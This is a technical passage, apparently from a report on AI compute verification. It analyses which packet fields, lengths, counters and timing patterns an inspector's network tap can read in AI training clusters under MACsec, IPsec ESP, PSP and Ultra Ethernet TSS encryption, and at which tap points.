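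In cluster mode, each card derives its own key from the domain key G:

sender key = KDF_G(epoch ‖ selected counter bits ‖ sender's identifier or IP address)

KDF is a key derivation function, a one-way function that anyone with G can compute. Its other inputs, apart from some fixed labels, are readable in the packet, so a receiver with G can compute any sender's key when a packet arrives, much as in PSP.

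The operator's management software distributes G and could save a copy. As with PSP's proposed group key, an inspector who received G could decrypt the whole group's traffic, in this case until the next key change. In cluster mode, the operator could disclose much less by handing over one card's key for a single interval between changes in the selected bits. The inspector could not use that key to compute any other. In the specification's example, the bits change every 2³² packets, or about every six minutes at 400 Gb/s with full-size frames. The decryption software would need to follow a recent version of the specification, because the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026) list a correction to how the two halves of the derived key fit together.

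### What the packet counter reveals

The 48-bit counter goes up by one for each packet a card sends in the domain, regardless of its destination or path. MACsec counts packets per cable and ESP per security association, so an inspector usually has to combine many counters to find how much one accelerator sends. With TSS, the inspector can get a good estimate from one counter.

A single packet is enough to put an upper bound on the payload a card has sent in the current epoch, because the counter starts at zero with each epoch and the packet contains all 48 bits of it. A reading of 10 billion means the card has sent about 10 billion packets since the epoch began, which at 4,096 bytes each could have carried at most 41 TB of payload. The true amount would be lower because acknowledgements and repeated packets also raise the counter.

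The counter restarts whenever the operator installs a new key. The consortium's members settled on a limit of between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets per key, depending on the security assumptions. On a busy 400 Gb/s link, direct mode would need a new key every 11 seconds to 34 minutes. The association number changes with the key, but the domain identifier stays the same, so the inspector can still track the job. In cluster mode, the counter continues through automatic key changes.

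A card that restarts without having saved its counter can't send again until it gets a new epoch or the domain gets a new key. If the operator assigns epochs per card, a visible change in one card's epoch probably means that the card restarted or rejoined the job.

TSS also combines the nonce with a secret mask before encryption. The mask changes only the input to the cipher, so the counter in the packet stays readable, although the method sounds like the PSP panel's idea of randomizing initialization vectors. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification 1.0.3 Release Notes* (2026) clarify how cards create the mask in direct mode, but they don't change what is readable.

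### Packet trimming

A congested switch normally drops packets that don't fit into its buffer, and the sender may not detect the loss until a timer runs out. With packet trimming, an optional feature of Ultra Ethernet, the switch cuts off the payload and forwards the start of the packet, often at higher priority. The receiver can then identify which packet lost its payload and request it again.

The switch doesn't need a key to trim a packet, but it removes the ICV along with the payload, so the receiver can't authenticate what is left. The receiver can still decrypt it, because AES-GCM doesn't need the end of a packet to decrypt the beginning. It then reads the sequence number from the decrypted delivery header and asks for the missing data. Because somebody on the path could have altered the headers, the specification forbids using a trimmed packet to open a delivery context or write to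 memory.

A trimmed packet still has its TSS header, so an inspector can read the domain identifier and counter. If one tap captures the full packet and a later tap captures only its beginning, a switch between them was congested. A tap before that switch captures both the original payload and its retransmission, so the inspector has to avoid counting the data twice. If a scheme stores a hash of each payload, a tap after the switch would hash only the fragment that remains, if any. That hash wouldn't match the operator's copy, so the tap would have to detect trimmed packets and log them separately.

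### Falcon inside PSP

The Open Compute Project's *OCP-NET-Falcon* specifies Falcon as a reliable transport for RDMA operations and for NVMe commands, which read and write storage drives. With a crypt offset of 0, PSP encrypts the Falcon header and everything after it, so an inspector can read only the headers before it. IPsec's ESP would encrypt the same data, and it has no offset setting that could leave part of that data readable.

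The offsets worked out for RoCEv2 don't apply to Falcon, because Falcon puts its own header in front of the RDMA operation. The Falcon specification also omits the changes that Falcon requires in the RDMA and NVMe layers, so interpreting those headers at a tap would require further documentation. If all of these headers are encrypted, the inspector has to use addresses or traffic patterns to separate storage traffic from exchanges between accelerators.

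### Native InfiniBand

InfiniBand networks have their own switches and cables. SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* reports that NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Ethernet equipment now far outsells its Quantum InfiniBand equipment, but an inspector may still find InfiniBand in existing clusters.

A native InfiniBand packet starts with an 8-byte local route header that contains the packet length, a priority level and 16-bit identifiers for the source and destination ports. Switches use the destination identifier to forward the packet, and it stays the same across the subnet, so a tap on any cable along the path shows which two ports are communicating. The inspector needs the operator's table of identifiers to match the ports to machines. Packets that cross between subnets also have a 40-byte global header with 128-bit addresses.

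The BTH comes next, with the same destination queue pair, operation code and sequence number fields as in RoCEv2. Switches don't need the queue pair to deliver a packet, though they may check the partition key in the same header. A middle packet of the 1 MiB write is 4,122 bytes, compared with 4,158 for RoCEv2. The whole packet is readable, including the payload.

InfiniBand's partition keys and remote keys only control access, and cards send them unencrypted. MACsec needs an Ethernet frame, while ESP, PSP and TSS need an IP header. IPsec can protect IP packets sent over InfiniBand, but native RDMA traffic isn't sent as IP packets. Taranov's sRDMA, a research design, would add encryption to the InfiniBand transport itself.

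Encrypting the payload between cards would also conflict with SHARP, a feature of NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches that adds up gradients from many accelerators as the data passes through, because a switch can't add up numbers in ordinary ciphertext. An operator willing to give up SHARP could have the accelerators encrypt their data before the network card reads it from memory. The inspector could then no longer read the 524,288 numbers in the 1 MiB write, but could still read the queue pair, the memory address and the transfer length.

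## How much do packet lengths and timing still give away?

A tap can measure a frame's length even when encryption hides the fields that give the packet's length, such as the one in the original UDP header. MACsec, ESP and PSP each add a predictable number of bytes to a RoCEv2 packet, so an inspector can subtract them to get the original size. From a series of these sizes, the inspector can often work out where each message starts and how long it is. In their normal modes, the three schemes also leave the pauses between bursts of traffic intact. Lengths can be hidden with little overhead in training traffic, but hiding timing can add a very large overhead.

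### Subtracting the overhead

In plaintext, a middle packet of the 1 MiB write consists of the Ethernet header, IP header, UDP header, BTH, payload, ICRC and frame check sequence:

14 + 20 + 8 + 12 + 4,096 + 4 + 4 = 4,158 bytes

| Encryption | Bytes added | Middle packet | First packet | Acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4,158 | 4,174 | 66 |
| MACsec | SecTAG 8 + ICV 16 = 24 | 4,182 | 4,198 | 90 |
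| MACsec with channel identifier | 24 + 8 = 32 | 4,190 | 4,206 | 98 |
| ESP, transport mode | SPI and sequence number 8 + IV 8 + trailer 4 + ICV 16 = 36 | 4,194 | 4,210 | 102 |
| ESP, tunnel mode | 36 + second IP header 20 = 56 | 4,214 | 4,230 | 122 |
| PSP, transport mode | UDP 8 + PSP header 16 + ICV 16 = 40 | 4,198 | 4,214 | 106 |

These figures assume IPv4 without options, no VLAN tag, AES-GCM with a 16-byte ICV, and PSP without a cookie. They include the frame check sequence but not the 20 bytes of preamble and gap between frames. Some sizes appear twice in the table, but an observer can tell which scheme is in use from the readable headers.

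Only the ESP trailer could vary in length. Kent requires the trailer to end on a 4-byte boundary, so ESP adds up to three bytes of padding before its last two bytes. RoCEv2 pads its payload to a multiple of four bytes, so ESP always adds exactly two bytes of padding. Hopps leaves out this padding in *RFC 9347* and so calculates a tunnel-mode overhead of 54 bytes instead of 56.

An inspector can work out the maximum payload size from frame lengths without knowing the exact configuration in advance. RoCEv2 allows only a few maximum payload sizes, all powers of two, and on a busy link most data frames are full. If most large frames on an ESP link are 4,194 bytes long, subtracting the headers gives a payload of 4,096 bytes. A VLAN tag or IPv6 would shift every frame length by a fixed amount.

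### Finding where a message begins and ends

The first packet of a write is 16 bytes longer than the others because it has the RETH. Under ESP in transport mode, the 1 MiB write appears as one frame of 4,210 bytes followed by 255 frames of 4,194. The next frame of 4,210 bytes marks the start of another message, so the inspector can count 256 packets and multiply by 4,096 to get the size of the write.

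Most messages don't fill their last packet, which makes the end easier to find. A write of 1,050,000 bytes takes 257 packets, and the last has only 1,424 bytes of payload. Its frame is 1,522 bytes long under ESP. Subtracting 98 bytes of headers and encryption gives the remainder:

256 × 4,096 + (1,522 − 98) = 1,050,000 bytes

Because RoCEv2 pads to four bytes, this method can overstate a message by up to three bytes. Small messages are more ambiguous. A short frame after a run of full ones could be the end of the same message or a separate single-packet write, which would carry 16 fewer bytes of payload because it includes a RETH.

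The method works best if the inspector can separate connections. PSP allows this if the operator gives every queue pair its own SPI. In NVIDIA's ESP example, all queue pairs between two cards share an association, and under MACsec everything on the cable looks like one stream. If two queue pairs send 1 MiB each at the same time, the inspector sees 512 data frames, two of them longer. The inspector can work out the total of 2 MiB from this, but not whether the messages were equal or one was three times as long as the other.

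Even then, the inspector can estimate the average message size from the share of longer frames alone. If one data frame in 256 has the extra 16 bytes, the average message has about 256 packets. A random sample of frames is enough. At 400 Gb/s, a tap that keeps one frame in a hundred would record about 100 of the longer frames in 0.2 seconds of continuous traffic, enough to estimate the average to within about 10%.

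Under MRC, every data packet has a RETH, so the first packet no longer stands out. The inspector can still look for short last packets, but a message that fills its last packet has no visible boundary. MRC also spreads a connection over many paths, so a tap on one path would miss most boundaries.

Retransmissions also distort the inspector's estimate of message size. Under go-back-N, the card resends everything from the missing packet onwards. *Orderly Management of Packets in RDMA by Eunomia* (2024) also describes selective repeat, in which the card resends only what is missing. Suppose the network loses packet 101 of the write and the sending card finds out after packet 150. Under go-back-N, a tap close to the sender would record 306 data frames instead of 256, so the inspector would overestimate the message by about 20%. Under selective repeat, the tap would record 257 frames.

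### Messages and tensors

A correctly measured message may still not match any block of data in the model. Training software usually leaves communication to a library such as NVIDIA's NCCL, which carries out "collectives", operations in which a group of accelerators exchange or add up data. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that version 2.19.1 divides each collective among several parallel channels and sends the data across the network through 512 KiB buffers. If NCCL sent our 1 MiB through these buffers, the inspector would see at least two messages of up to 128 packets. A full buffer is the same size for every model, so the total volume and any partly filled buffers are more informative.

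NCCL's low-latency protocols also add flags to the data. LL, used for the smallest transfers, sends a 4-byte flag with every 4 bytes of data, which doubles the payload. LL128 adds an 8-byte flag to every 120 bytes of data. For large transfers, NCCL typically uses a protocol without these flags. An inspector who knows the library's version and settings can correct for all this, but packet lengths alone don't show which protocol NCCL used.

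Training repeats the same few kinds of messages, which makes their sizes easier to infer. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) found 202 collectives per GPU in one training iteration of Llama 8B, but only 15 distinct combinations of type, size and communication settings, three of which were negligibly small. When messages from different queue pairs overlap, an inspector could probably distinguish some sizes by comparing many iterations, even if those sizes are ambiguous in a single one.

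### Acknowledgements and congestion notifications

RoCEv2 sends acknowledgements as separate packets, even when both cards are sending data. Under ESP in transport mode, each is a 102-byte frame, so the inspector can recognize them. The delay between a data frame and the next acknowledgement gives only a rough round-trip time, because a card may acknowledge several packets at once and encryption hides which ones. A negative acknowledgement, which reports a missing packet, has the same length as a positive one.

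A congestion notification is 78 bytes in plaintext over IPv4 and 114 under ESP in transport mode, 12 bytes longer than an acknowledgement. An RDMA read request is the same size, but the traffic that follows usually distinguishes the two. A read request brings data back to the card that sent it, whereas a congestion notification should make the card that receives it slow down. The inspector can therefore still infer congestion from the size of these packets, even if the operator encrypts with ESP in tunnel mode and doesn't give them their own traffic class.

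### Bursts and pauses

Training traffic comes in bursts because accelerators alternate between computing and exchanging results. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, recorded what one GPU sent while training a 145-billion-parameter model and found a regular "On-Off" pattern, with similar durations each time. *HyGra* (2026) describes the same periodic rise and fall in traffic between servers, with gradients exchanged right after they are computed.

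All three encryption schemes preserve this pattern of bursts and pauses, because the card encrypts each packet as it leaves and sends nothing while the accelerator has nothing to send. Any delay from encryption is tiny compared with a pause of several milliseconds, so an inspector can measure how long a burst lasts, how many bytes it contains and how long it takes to recur. These measurements are possible even under MACsec, as long as other jobs' traffic doesn't fill the pauses on the cable being inspected. Pauses are more likely to stay empty on the cable to a server than on cables between switches, where traffic from many accelerators mixes.

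### Padding packets to the same length

ESP's ordinary padding field can add up to 255 bytes. That would cover the 16-byte difference between the first packet and the others, but not the difference between a full packet and an acknowledgement. Kent considers this field too small to hide traffic patterns and specifies separate traffic-flow confidentiality (TFC) padding, which the sender inserts after the payload. The receiver can find where the real data ends from the inner IP header in tunnel mode, or from the UDP length field with RoCEv2 in transport mode, neither of which the inspector can read.

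If the operator padded every data frame of the 1 MiB write to 4,210 bytes, the 255 shorter frames would each grow by 16 bytes:

255 × 16 = 4,080 bytes, or about 0.4% of the traffic

Large training messages consist almost entirely of full packets, so padding all frames to the same length adds very little traffic. Padding each acknowledgement from 102 to 4,210 bytes adds about the same amount again if the receiver sends one per message. If it acknowledged every packet, there would be as much padding in one direction as data in the other.

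Linux doesn't allow TFC padding when a network card handles IPsec, however. RDMA needs the card to do all the IPsec processing, and Klassert's *xfrm_device.c*, the part of the kernel that passes this work to the card, rejects TFC padding with the message that it "can't be offloaded". A patch from an NVIDIA engineer, *xfrm* (Romanovsky, 2023), let cards put ESP inside UDP but kept the ban on TFC padding, which was still in the kernel source in April 2026. A card with its own control software could in principle get around the ban. Processing the packets in software isn't a realistic alternative, since the Linux kernel documentation's *XFRM device* warns that IPsec without hardware help can reduce a 10 Gb/s link to under 1 Gb/s.

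PSP has no padding. Its users could round each message up to a multiple of 4,096 bytes in software, which would hide the remainder but leave the longer first packet visible.

### Sending at a constant rate

Making all frames the same length hides message boundaries but not bursts of traffic. To hide the bursts too, the operator has to send traffic during the pauses. ESP lets a sender insert dummy packets, marked with protocol number 59 in the encrypted trailer, so an inspector can't distinguish them from real packets of the same length.

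IP Traffic Flow Security (IP-TFS), which Hopps specifies in RFC 9347, replaces variable traffic with a constant stream. The sender puts fixed-size packets into an IPsec tunnel at a fixed rate, so an inspector sees an unbroken series of equal frames. Each outer packet can contain several inner packets or parts of them, and the sender adds padding only when no real data is waiting. The ESP sequence number still increases by one with each outer packet, but because this includes padding, the increase reflects elapsed time rather than the amount of traffic. Unlike ordinary tunnel mode, IP-TFS doesn't copy the DSCP field to the outer header by default, and it leaves ECN off because those bits could carry hidden information.

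Combining packets makes the format quite efficient. With 9,000-byte outer packets, each has 8,942 bytes of room after 58 bytes of overhead. The IP packets of the 1 MiB write add up to 1,059,856 bytes and fit into 119 outer packets:

119 × 9,018 bytes per frame = 1,073,142 bytes

Ordinary tunnel mode sends 256 frames totaling 1,078,800 bytes, slightly more than IP-TFS. Almost all the overhead of IP-TFS therefore comes from the padding it sends during pauses.

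How much padding that is depends on how often the link would be idle. Li and colleagues measured five production jobs on 384 to 1,664 GPUs, and communication took up to 20%, 27%, 43%, 53% and 55% of the iteration time. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a similar range of 20% to 50%, citing a performance model by the research institute IMEC. Take an iteration that lasts one second, during which the card uses the full 400 Gb/s whenever it communicates. The operator can run the tunnel at the full rate or save bandwidth by choosing a lower one:

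| Constant rate | Job with 20% communication: iteration time, share of padding | Job with 55% communication: iteration time, share of padding |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 1.0 s, 80% | 1.0 s, 45% |
| 200 Gb/s | 1.2 s, 67% | 1.55 s, 29% |
| 100 Gb/s | 1.6 s, 50% | 2.65 s, 17% |

At the full rate, between 180 and 320 of the 400 Gb/s would be padding. Halving the rate would slow training by 20% to 55%. These figures hold only if communication never overlaps with computation, so the slowdown in practice would often be smaller. The measured communication times may also include exchanges inside a server, which never reach an Ethernet cable, so the share of padding on the cable could be higher.

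Some jobs could run at a lower network rate without slowing down much. Bonato and colleagues modeled how running times respond to network speed, using traces from up to 4,096 GPUs. Grok-1's running time stayed nearly the same across a wide range of bandwidths and latencies, while Llama 70B's was limited mostly by bandwidth. An operator could hide a job like Grok-1 with fairly little slowdown, but hiding one like Llama 70B would slow it down a lot.

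The table's figures also apply only to a card that talks to one other card. With 64 peers and a tunnel to each, dividing 400 Gb/s equally leaves 6.25 Gb/s per tunnel. The 1 MiB write would then take 1.3 milliseconds instead of 21 microseconds, even if the other 63 tunnels carried only padding. In 2005, Kent called a constant rate "unlikely to be practical" with several active security associations. Hopps also describes a mode that adjusts the rate to congestion. An observer can see that rate, and it gives away information about the hidden traffic if that traffic affects the congestion.

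strongSwan's *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*, documentation for a widely used IPsec program, reports that the Linux kernel has been able to combine and split packets since version 6.14 but doesn't pad smaller packets and doesn't yet support IP-TFS. An operator who selected AGGFRAG mode today would make the boundaries between packets harder to detect but leave bursts of traffic visible.

### MAC privacy protection

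MACsec has its own extension against traffic analysis, IEEE 802.1AEdk, published as an amendment in August 2023 (IEEE, 2023). The sending port puts the whole original frame, including its MAC addresses, inside a larger frame and encrypts that with MACsec, so the readable addresses are those of the two devices that add and remove the protection. Hiding the original addresses achieves little on a routed fabric, where they identify only the two ends of the cable.

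*MAC Privacy protection* (Seaman, 2022) describes a MACsec extension with two modes. A "privacy frame" holds an original frame and optional padding, which hides the frame's length but not when the port sent it. A "privacy channel" sends frames of a fixed size at regular intervals, and each can contain several original frames, fragments of frames, or only padding. With a privacy channel, an inspector on the cable can't see message sizes or bursts, and the MACsec packet number rises steadily whether or not the accelerators are communicating.

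*MACsec Privacy Frame Stats* (Fedyk, 2021) gives the encapsulation overhead as 52 bytes per outer frame, plus 2 bytes for each complete original frame or 6 for each fragment. These working slides predate the finished standard, so the final numbers may differ slightly. In Fedyk's example, 250 outer frames totaling 393,000 bytes carry 170,516 bytes of original frames, and 107 of the 250 contain only padding.

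This wastes less capacity than IP-TFS because the port at the other end of the cable removes the padding, so it never takes up capacity inside a switch or on the next cable. One channel also covers all the traffic on the cable, so there is no need to divide the bandwidth among peers. If the channel runs at the cable's full speed, padding fills only the time when the cable would otherwise be idle. With outer frames of about 9,000 bytes, the overhead is around 1%.

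Packing and padding also add delay. IEEE 802.1's *MAC Privacy protection*, the original proposal, describes them as "clearly not a free lunch". A 9,000-byte frame takes about 0.18 microseconds to send at 400 Gb/s, and a packet might have to wait about that long on each cable, or roughly 0.7 microseconds over the four cables in the earlier example. This would hardly affect most large transfers, but it could matter for small messages that other work depends on.

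Seaman's overview says the extension is meant mainly for fixed links with guaranteed bandwidth, which also describes a direct cable in a cluster. But it protects only the cable, because each switch restores the original frames. A mirror port on the switch would still show their sizes and timing.

There is little sign that anyone uses MAC privacy protection in AI clusters. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *MAC Privacy Linux Kernel Module* describes a project to write an open implementation and a Wireshark decoder, and notes that no open-source MAC privacy traffic is available for analysis. A software module would also be of limited use at 400 Gb/s, where a port must send a 9,000-byte frame every 0.18 microseconds. If an operator turned on a privacy channel, anyone watching the cable could tell, because it would carry equal-sized frames at equal intervals even when no job was running,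 unlike ordinary training traffic.

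## What would an inspector see at each tap point in clusters as built today?

What an inspector can read depends on the tap's location and the encryption. A tap on an unencrypted cable to a server captures complete RoCEv2 packets. A tap on a fiber between two buildings, where operators commonly use MACsec, may reveal little more than frame lengths and a counter. Encryption inside the building varies. AWS automatically encrypts the traffic between its accelerator servers, Google uses PSP, and NVIDIA offers encryption as an optional feature.

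### The readable fields side by side

In the table below, the tap is on a cable that carries RoCEv2 without a VXLAN overlay. MACsec encrypts everything after its SecTAG, and PSP runs in transport mode. The last column applies to a crypt offset of 5 or more. The stream handle is any readable value that separates one RDMA connection from another. "Conditional" means the answer depends on a setting or the equipment.

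| Field | Plaintext | MACsec on the cable | ESP transport | ESP tunnel | PSP, offset 0 | PSP, offset past the BTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC addresses | Readable | Readable | Readable | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| VLAN tag | Readable | Conditional | Readable | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Server IP addresses | Readable | Hidden | Readable | Conditional | Readable | Readable |
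| DSCP and ECN | Readable | Hidden | Readable | Conditional | Readable | Readable |
| Original UDP ports | Readable | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Readable |
| Queue pair | Readable | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Readable |
| Operation code | Readable | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Readable |
| RDMA length | Readable | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Conditional |
| Packet length | Readable | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Readable | Readable |
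| Stream handle | Readable | Hidden | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Readable |
| Packet counter | Readable | Readable | Readable | Readable | Conditional | Readable |

Most of the conditional cells depend on how the operator configures the scheme. MACsec hides the VLAN tag unless the equipment puts it in front of the SecTAG. ESP's tunnel mode hides the servers' addresses only when the servers sit behind a shared gateway, and the operator can choose the outer DSCP value. With PSP, the RDMA length is readable only if the offset reaches past the RETH. An SPI can identify one connection or many. PSP normally has a timestamp where ESP has a counter.

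Packet length is conditional under MACsec and ESP because both allow padding, which can hide a packet's original length. Few operators are likely to use padding yet, so an inspector can expect to read packet lengths in every column.

Two fields marked "readable" can differ greatly in how useful they are to an inspector. For example, MACsec's counter covers a whole cable, while the sequence number in the BTH covers a single connection. The table leaves out the payload, which an inspector can read only when the traffic is in plaintext. The column that applies to a packet can also change along its path, for example if the operator uses MACsec between switches but not on the cables to servers.

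The rows also describe only RoCEv2. In MetaRoCE, as Meta describes it, the UDP source port identifies a path through the fabric, and one connection can replace the dozens of queue pairs that two servers would otherwise open. An inspector who applied RoCEv2's rules to unencrypted MetaRoCE packets could miscount connections even after reading every field.

### Taps on the server's cable

NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* is a reference design for clusters of GB300 NVL72 racks, each with 18 servers of four GPUs. The servers connect to leaf switches, and spine switches connect the leaves to one another. In an eight-rack cluster of 576 GPUs, an inspector could tap any of the accelerator network's 1,152 cables between servers and leaves, or another 1,152 between leaves and spines. Each GPU has two 400 Gb/s links, which lead to separate sets of switches, so a tap on only one link would miss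 about half of the GPU's Ethernet traffic.

A tap on a server's cable can link traffic to an accelerator by position alone. Even if MACsec hides the IP addresses, the inspector knows which card is at the end of the cable and can count its frames from the packet number. This tap also captures traffic that goes up to a leaf switch and straight back down to another server.

Unfortunately, these cables are also among the hardest to tap. Operators often use copper for links of up to 3 to 5 meters, and nacicankaya explains that a copper signal can't be split passively the way light can. The tap has to receive the signal, reconstruct the bits and send them on. Chips called retimers already do this, adding about 60 nanoseconds per hop, but their makers would have to add an output for the copy. nacicankaya expects at least a year of preparation before such taps could be manufactured. Fiber can also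 be hard to tap. Short links often use multimode fiber, and no suitable amplifier exists to replace the light a splitter diverts, so the operator might have to replace the optical modules.

No Ethernet tap covers NVLink traffic inside an NVIDIA rack. In the GB300 design, NVLink gives each of the 72 GPUs 900 GB/s in each direction, nine times the 100 GB/s that each has on Ethernet. Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000 accelerators on their own interconnect, and nacicankaya points out that a frontier training run could finish inside one pod without any of its traffic crossing a tap on the network between pods. For such systems, an inspector would have to use taps at the edge of the building and on the storage network.

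### Taps between leaf and spine switches

nacicankaya expects the cables between leaf and spine switches to be the lowest practical level for taps in most clusters. These cables are longer, so they are more likely to use fiber that a splitter can tap.

However, traffic between two servers on the same leaf never reaches the spine. In NVIDIA's eight-rack design, each leaf has cables to 36 servers across two racks and connects the GPUs that have the same position in each server. GPU 1 in one server can reach GPU 1 in any of the other 35 through a single leaf. Training software often exchanges gradients between GPUs in matching positions, so a job confined to those two racks could keep much of its traffic off the spine.

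A tap on one of these cables also captures only part of the traffic a leaf sends to the spines, because each leaf in the design has 36 such cables. With plain RoCEv2, each connection takes one path, so the tap would capture roughly one connection in 36, but all of that connection's packets in that direction. MRC and MetaRoCE spread each connection over many paths, so the tap would capture a few packets from many connections, and an inspector could rarely follow a complete message.

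With MACsec on, nothing readable on these cables identifies a server, whereas ESP's transport mode and PSP leave the servers' addresses readable.

### Taps inside a switch

A tap inside a switch copies packets after the entry port has removed MACsec, so the inspector can read whatever the network cards didn't encrypt. The tap also captures traffic that stays within one leaf switch. One such tap is nacicankaya's "tapswitch", a switching chip with an extra output that copies a sample of its traffic. The extra circuits would need very little chip area and wouldn't delay packets, but only the chip's manufacturer can add them. The same method could in principle cover NVLink, since NVLink also has switches.

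An inspector at this position has to sample the traffic. The 36 server cables of a leaf in NVIDIA's design can deliver 14.4 Tb/s, so a single 400 Gb/s monitoring port could copy at most about 3% of what the servers send at full load. Copying only the first 128 bytes of each packet would let the port cover a much larger share of the packets and still capture all the RoCEv2 headers on an ordinary frame.

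### Taps between buildings

Links between buildings used to matter little for training, but Meta is designing MetaRoCE for single jobs that span buildings thousands of kilometers apart. Such jobs would send gradients and other accelerator traffic across these links.

Operators are also most likely to encrypt the links between data centers. Microsoft's *Define network encryption requirements* states that Microsoft uses MACsec when Azure traffic moves between data centers outside its physical control. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* states that AWS encrypts all data between its regions at the physical layer before the data leaves its secured facilities, and that it also encrypts all traffic between its availability zones (separate groups of data centers within a region). An inspector who taps a MACsec-protected fiber could read the fields in the MACsec column, but physical-layer encryption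 might hide those fields too.

A better place to tap would be inside the building, before the traffic reaches the edge device that encrypts it. MACsec protects only one link at a time, as AWS's *MAC Security in Direct Connect* notes, so the cable just behind that device may carry the same packets without MACsec.

Finding unencrypted packets to tap may get harder. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC*, an overview of security protocols for these networks, reports a trend toward putting MACsec into the optical modules for long-distance links. If the module plugs directly into a switch or router, the unencrypted packets exist only inside that machine, and every fiber leaving the port carries MACsec. The inspector would then need to tap inside the machine or one cable further back.

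### MACsec over PSP

Operators can combine MACsec, IPsec and TSS because each encrypts a different part of the packet. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI*, an article that promotes Rambus' products, recommends MACsec for individual links, IPsec between clusters and data centers, and TSS for separating jobs. Rambus sells all three, which is a reason to be careful with the claim that operators need more than one.

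Suppose the sending card encrypts the 1 MiB write with PSP at an offset of 0 and then applies MACsec at its port. PSP increases a middle packet from 4,158 bytes to 4,198, and MACsec then increases it to 4,222. On the cable, MACsec hides the IP header, the outer UDP header and the PSP header, so the inspector can read only the fields in the MACsec column, as if the card hadn't used PSP.

The first switch removes the MACsec layer to route the packet, so a tap inside the switch can read the servers' addresses, the traffic class, the SPI and PSP's timestamp. It can't read the queue pair or the payload, because the switch has no PSP key.

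When an operator uses both MACsec and PSP, an inspector can't read the payload anywhere between the two servers' network cards, and has to tap the inside of a switch even to learn which servers are communicating. If the operator used only MACsec, that switch tap would also expose the payload, and if the operator used only PSP, a cable tap would be enough to see the servers' addresses.

With a crypt offset of 5, PSP leaves the queue pair and operation code readable, but an operator could still hide them on any cable by turning on MACsec there. An agreement that required a particular offset would also have to restrict MACsec on the tapped cables or put the taps inside the switches.

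Frame length can reveal a second layer of encryption under MACsec. If an inspector on the cable subtracts MACsec's 24 bytes from the length of the most common large frame and gets 4,198 bytes, the result is 40 bytes more than a plain RoCEv2 frame over IPv4. This matches PSP in transport mode. ESP in transport mode would give 4,194 bytes.

### VXLAN and the addresses of switches

Even without encryption, a tap may record switch addresses instead of the server addresses the inspector wanted. Juniper's *AI Data Center Multitenancy with EVPN/VXLAN* (2025) contains the full design of the VXLAN-based GPU cluster in the earlier sections.

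When a GPU sends data to a GPU on another leaf, the first leaf looks up the destination in that tenant's routing table and finds an entry pointing to the other leaf. It adds outer IP addresses, which are the two leaves' loopback addresses and belong to each switch rather than to any one port. According to Juniper, the spine routes the packet by the outer header without processing the VXLAN header inside. The second leaf removes the outer headers, uses the VXLAN number to find the tenant's routing table, and delivers the original packet.

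On the cables to and from the spine, a tap that reads only the first IP header will record the traffic as passing between two leaf switches. If each leaf served 36 cards, as in NVIDIA's design, one pair of outer addresses could represent any of 1,296 pairs of cards. The tap would also see UDP port 4789, which indicates VXLAN, instead of RoCEv2's port 4791, so it might not recognize the packet as RDMA.

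The GPUs' addresses are still in the packet, further back. Juniper tested the design with RoCEv2 over IPv6. In such a frame, the BTH starts 62 bytes in on the cable to a server, 112 bytes in with an outer IPv4 header, and 132 bytes in with an outer IPv6 header. The inner and outer headers can use different IP versions, so the tap has to calculate the BTH's position for each packet.

Traffic between two GPUs on the same leaf gets no VXLAN header, and neither does any packet on the cable between a server and its leaf. Which addresses come first in a packet depends only on the tap's position. Juniper (2026), however, describes front-end networks (which connect servers to users and storage) where the tunnel starts on a DPU in the server. An inspector tapping the server's own cable would then see the tunnel's addresses first.

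VXLAN is in use on real GPU clusters as well as in test designs. Cisco's *Building AI/ML Data Center Fabric using VXLAN EVPN for GPUaaS* reports that a large company built a VXLAN network for 88 eight-GPU servers, with room for 96.

### What operators encrypt today

Sources disagree about how common encryption is inside AI clusters. nacicankaya wrote in April 2026 that most frontier AI compute runs on unencrypted internal networks, and listed Google's TPUs, AWS's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and AMD's Instinct GPUs among the accelerators whose interconnects don't encrypt traffic.

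AWS's own documents conflict with this, at least for traffic between servers. AWS accelerator servers communicate over the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), AWS's equivalent of an RDMA network card. AWS's *Data protection* states that its hardware encrypts EFA traffic between cluster members automatically and without slowing it down. The EC2 documentation lists the server types that do this, including the NVIDIA-based P4d, P5 and P6 families and the Trainium-based Trn1 and Trn2. Both servers must be in the same region and in the same virtual network or in directly connected ones, with no load balancer or similar service between them, conditions a training cluster would normally meet. *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2* states that EFA can access accelerator memory directly on both NVIDIA and Trainium servers, so the encrypted traffic should include gradients and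 similar data.

Both accounts could be right if nacicankaya means only the direct links between chips, which are separate from EFA. But AWS's documentation is the better evidence for the cables between servers. It specifies authenticated encryption with 256-bit keys but not a packet format, so an inspector couldn't assume that any column of the table applies.

Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh wrote in 2022 that Google had gradually begun encrypting almost all its data in transit. Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit*, last updated in April 2025, states that Google uses PSP within and between its data centers. It treats NVLink and ICI, the interconnect between TPUs, as separate from the networks it describes, and doesn't state whether Google encrypts them. Google's RDMA traffic between servers is probably encrypted, since Falcon runs over PSP. Traffic between TPUs in the same pod could well be plaintext,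 as nacicankaya reports, but it doesn't run over Ethernet.

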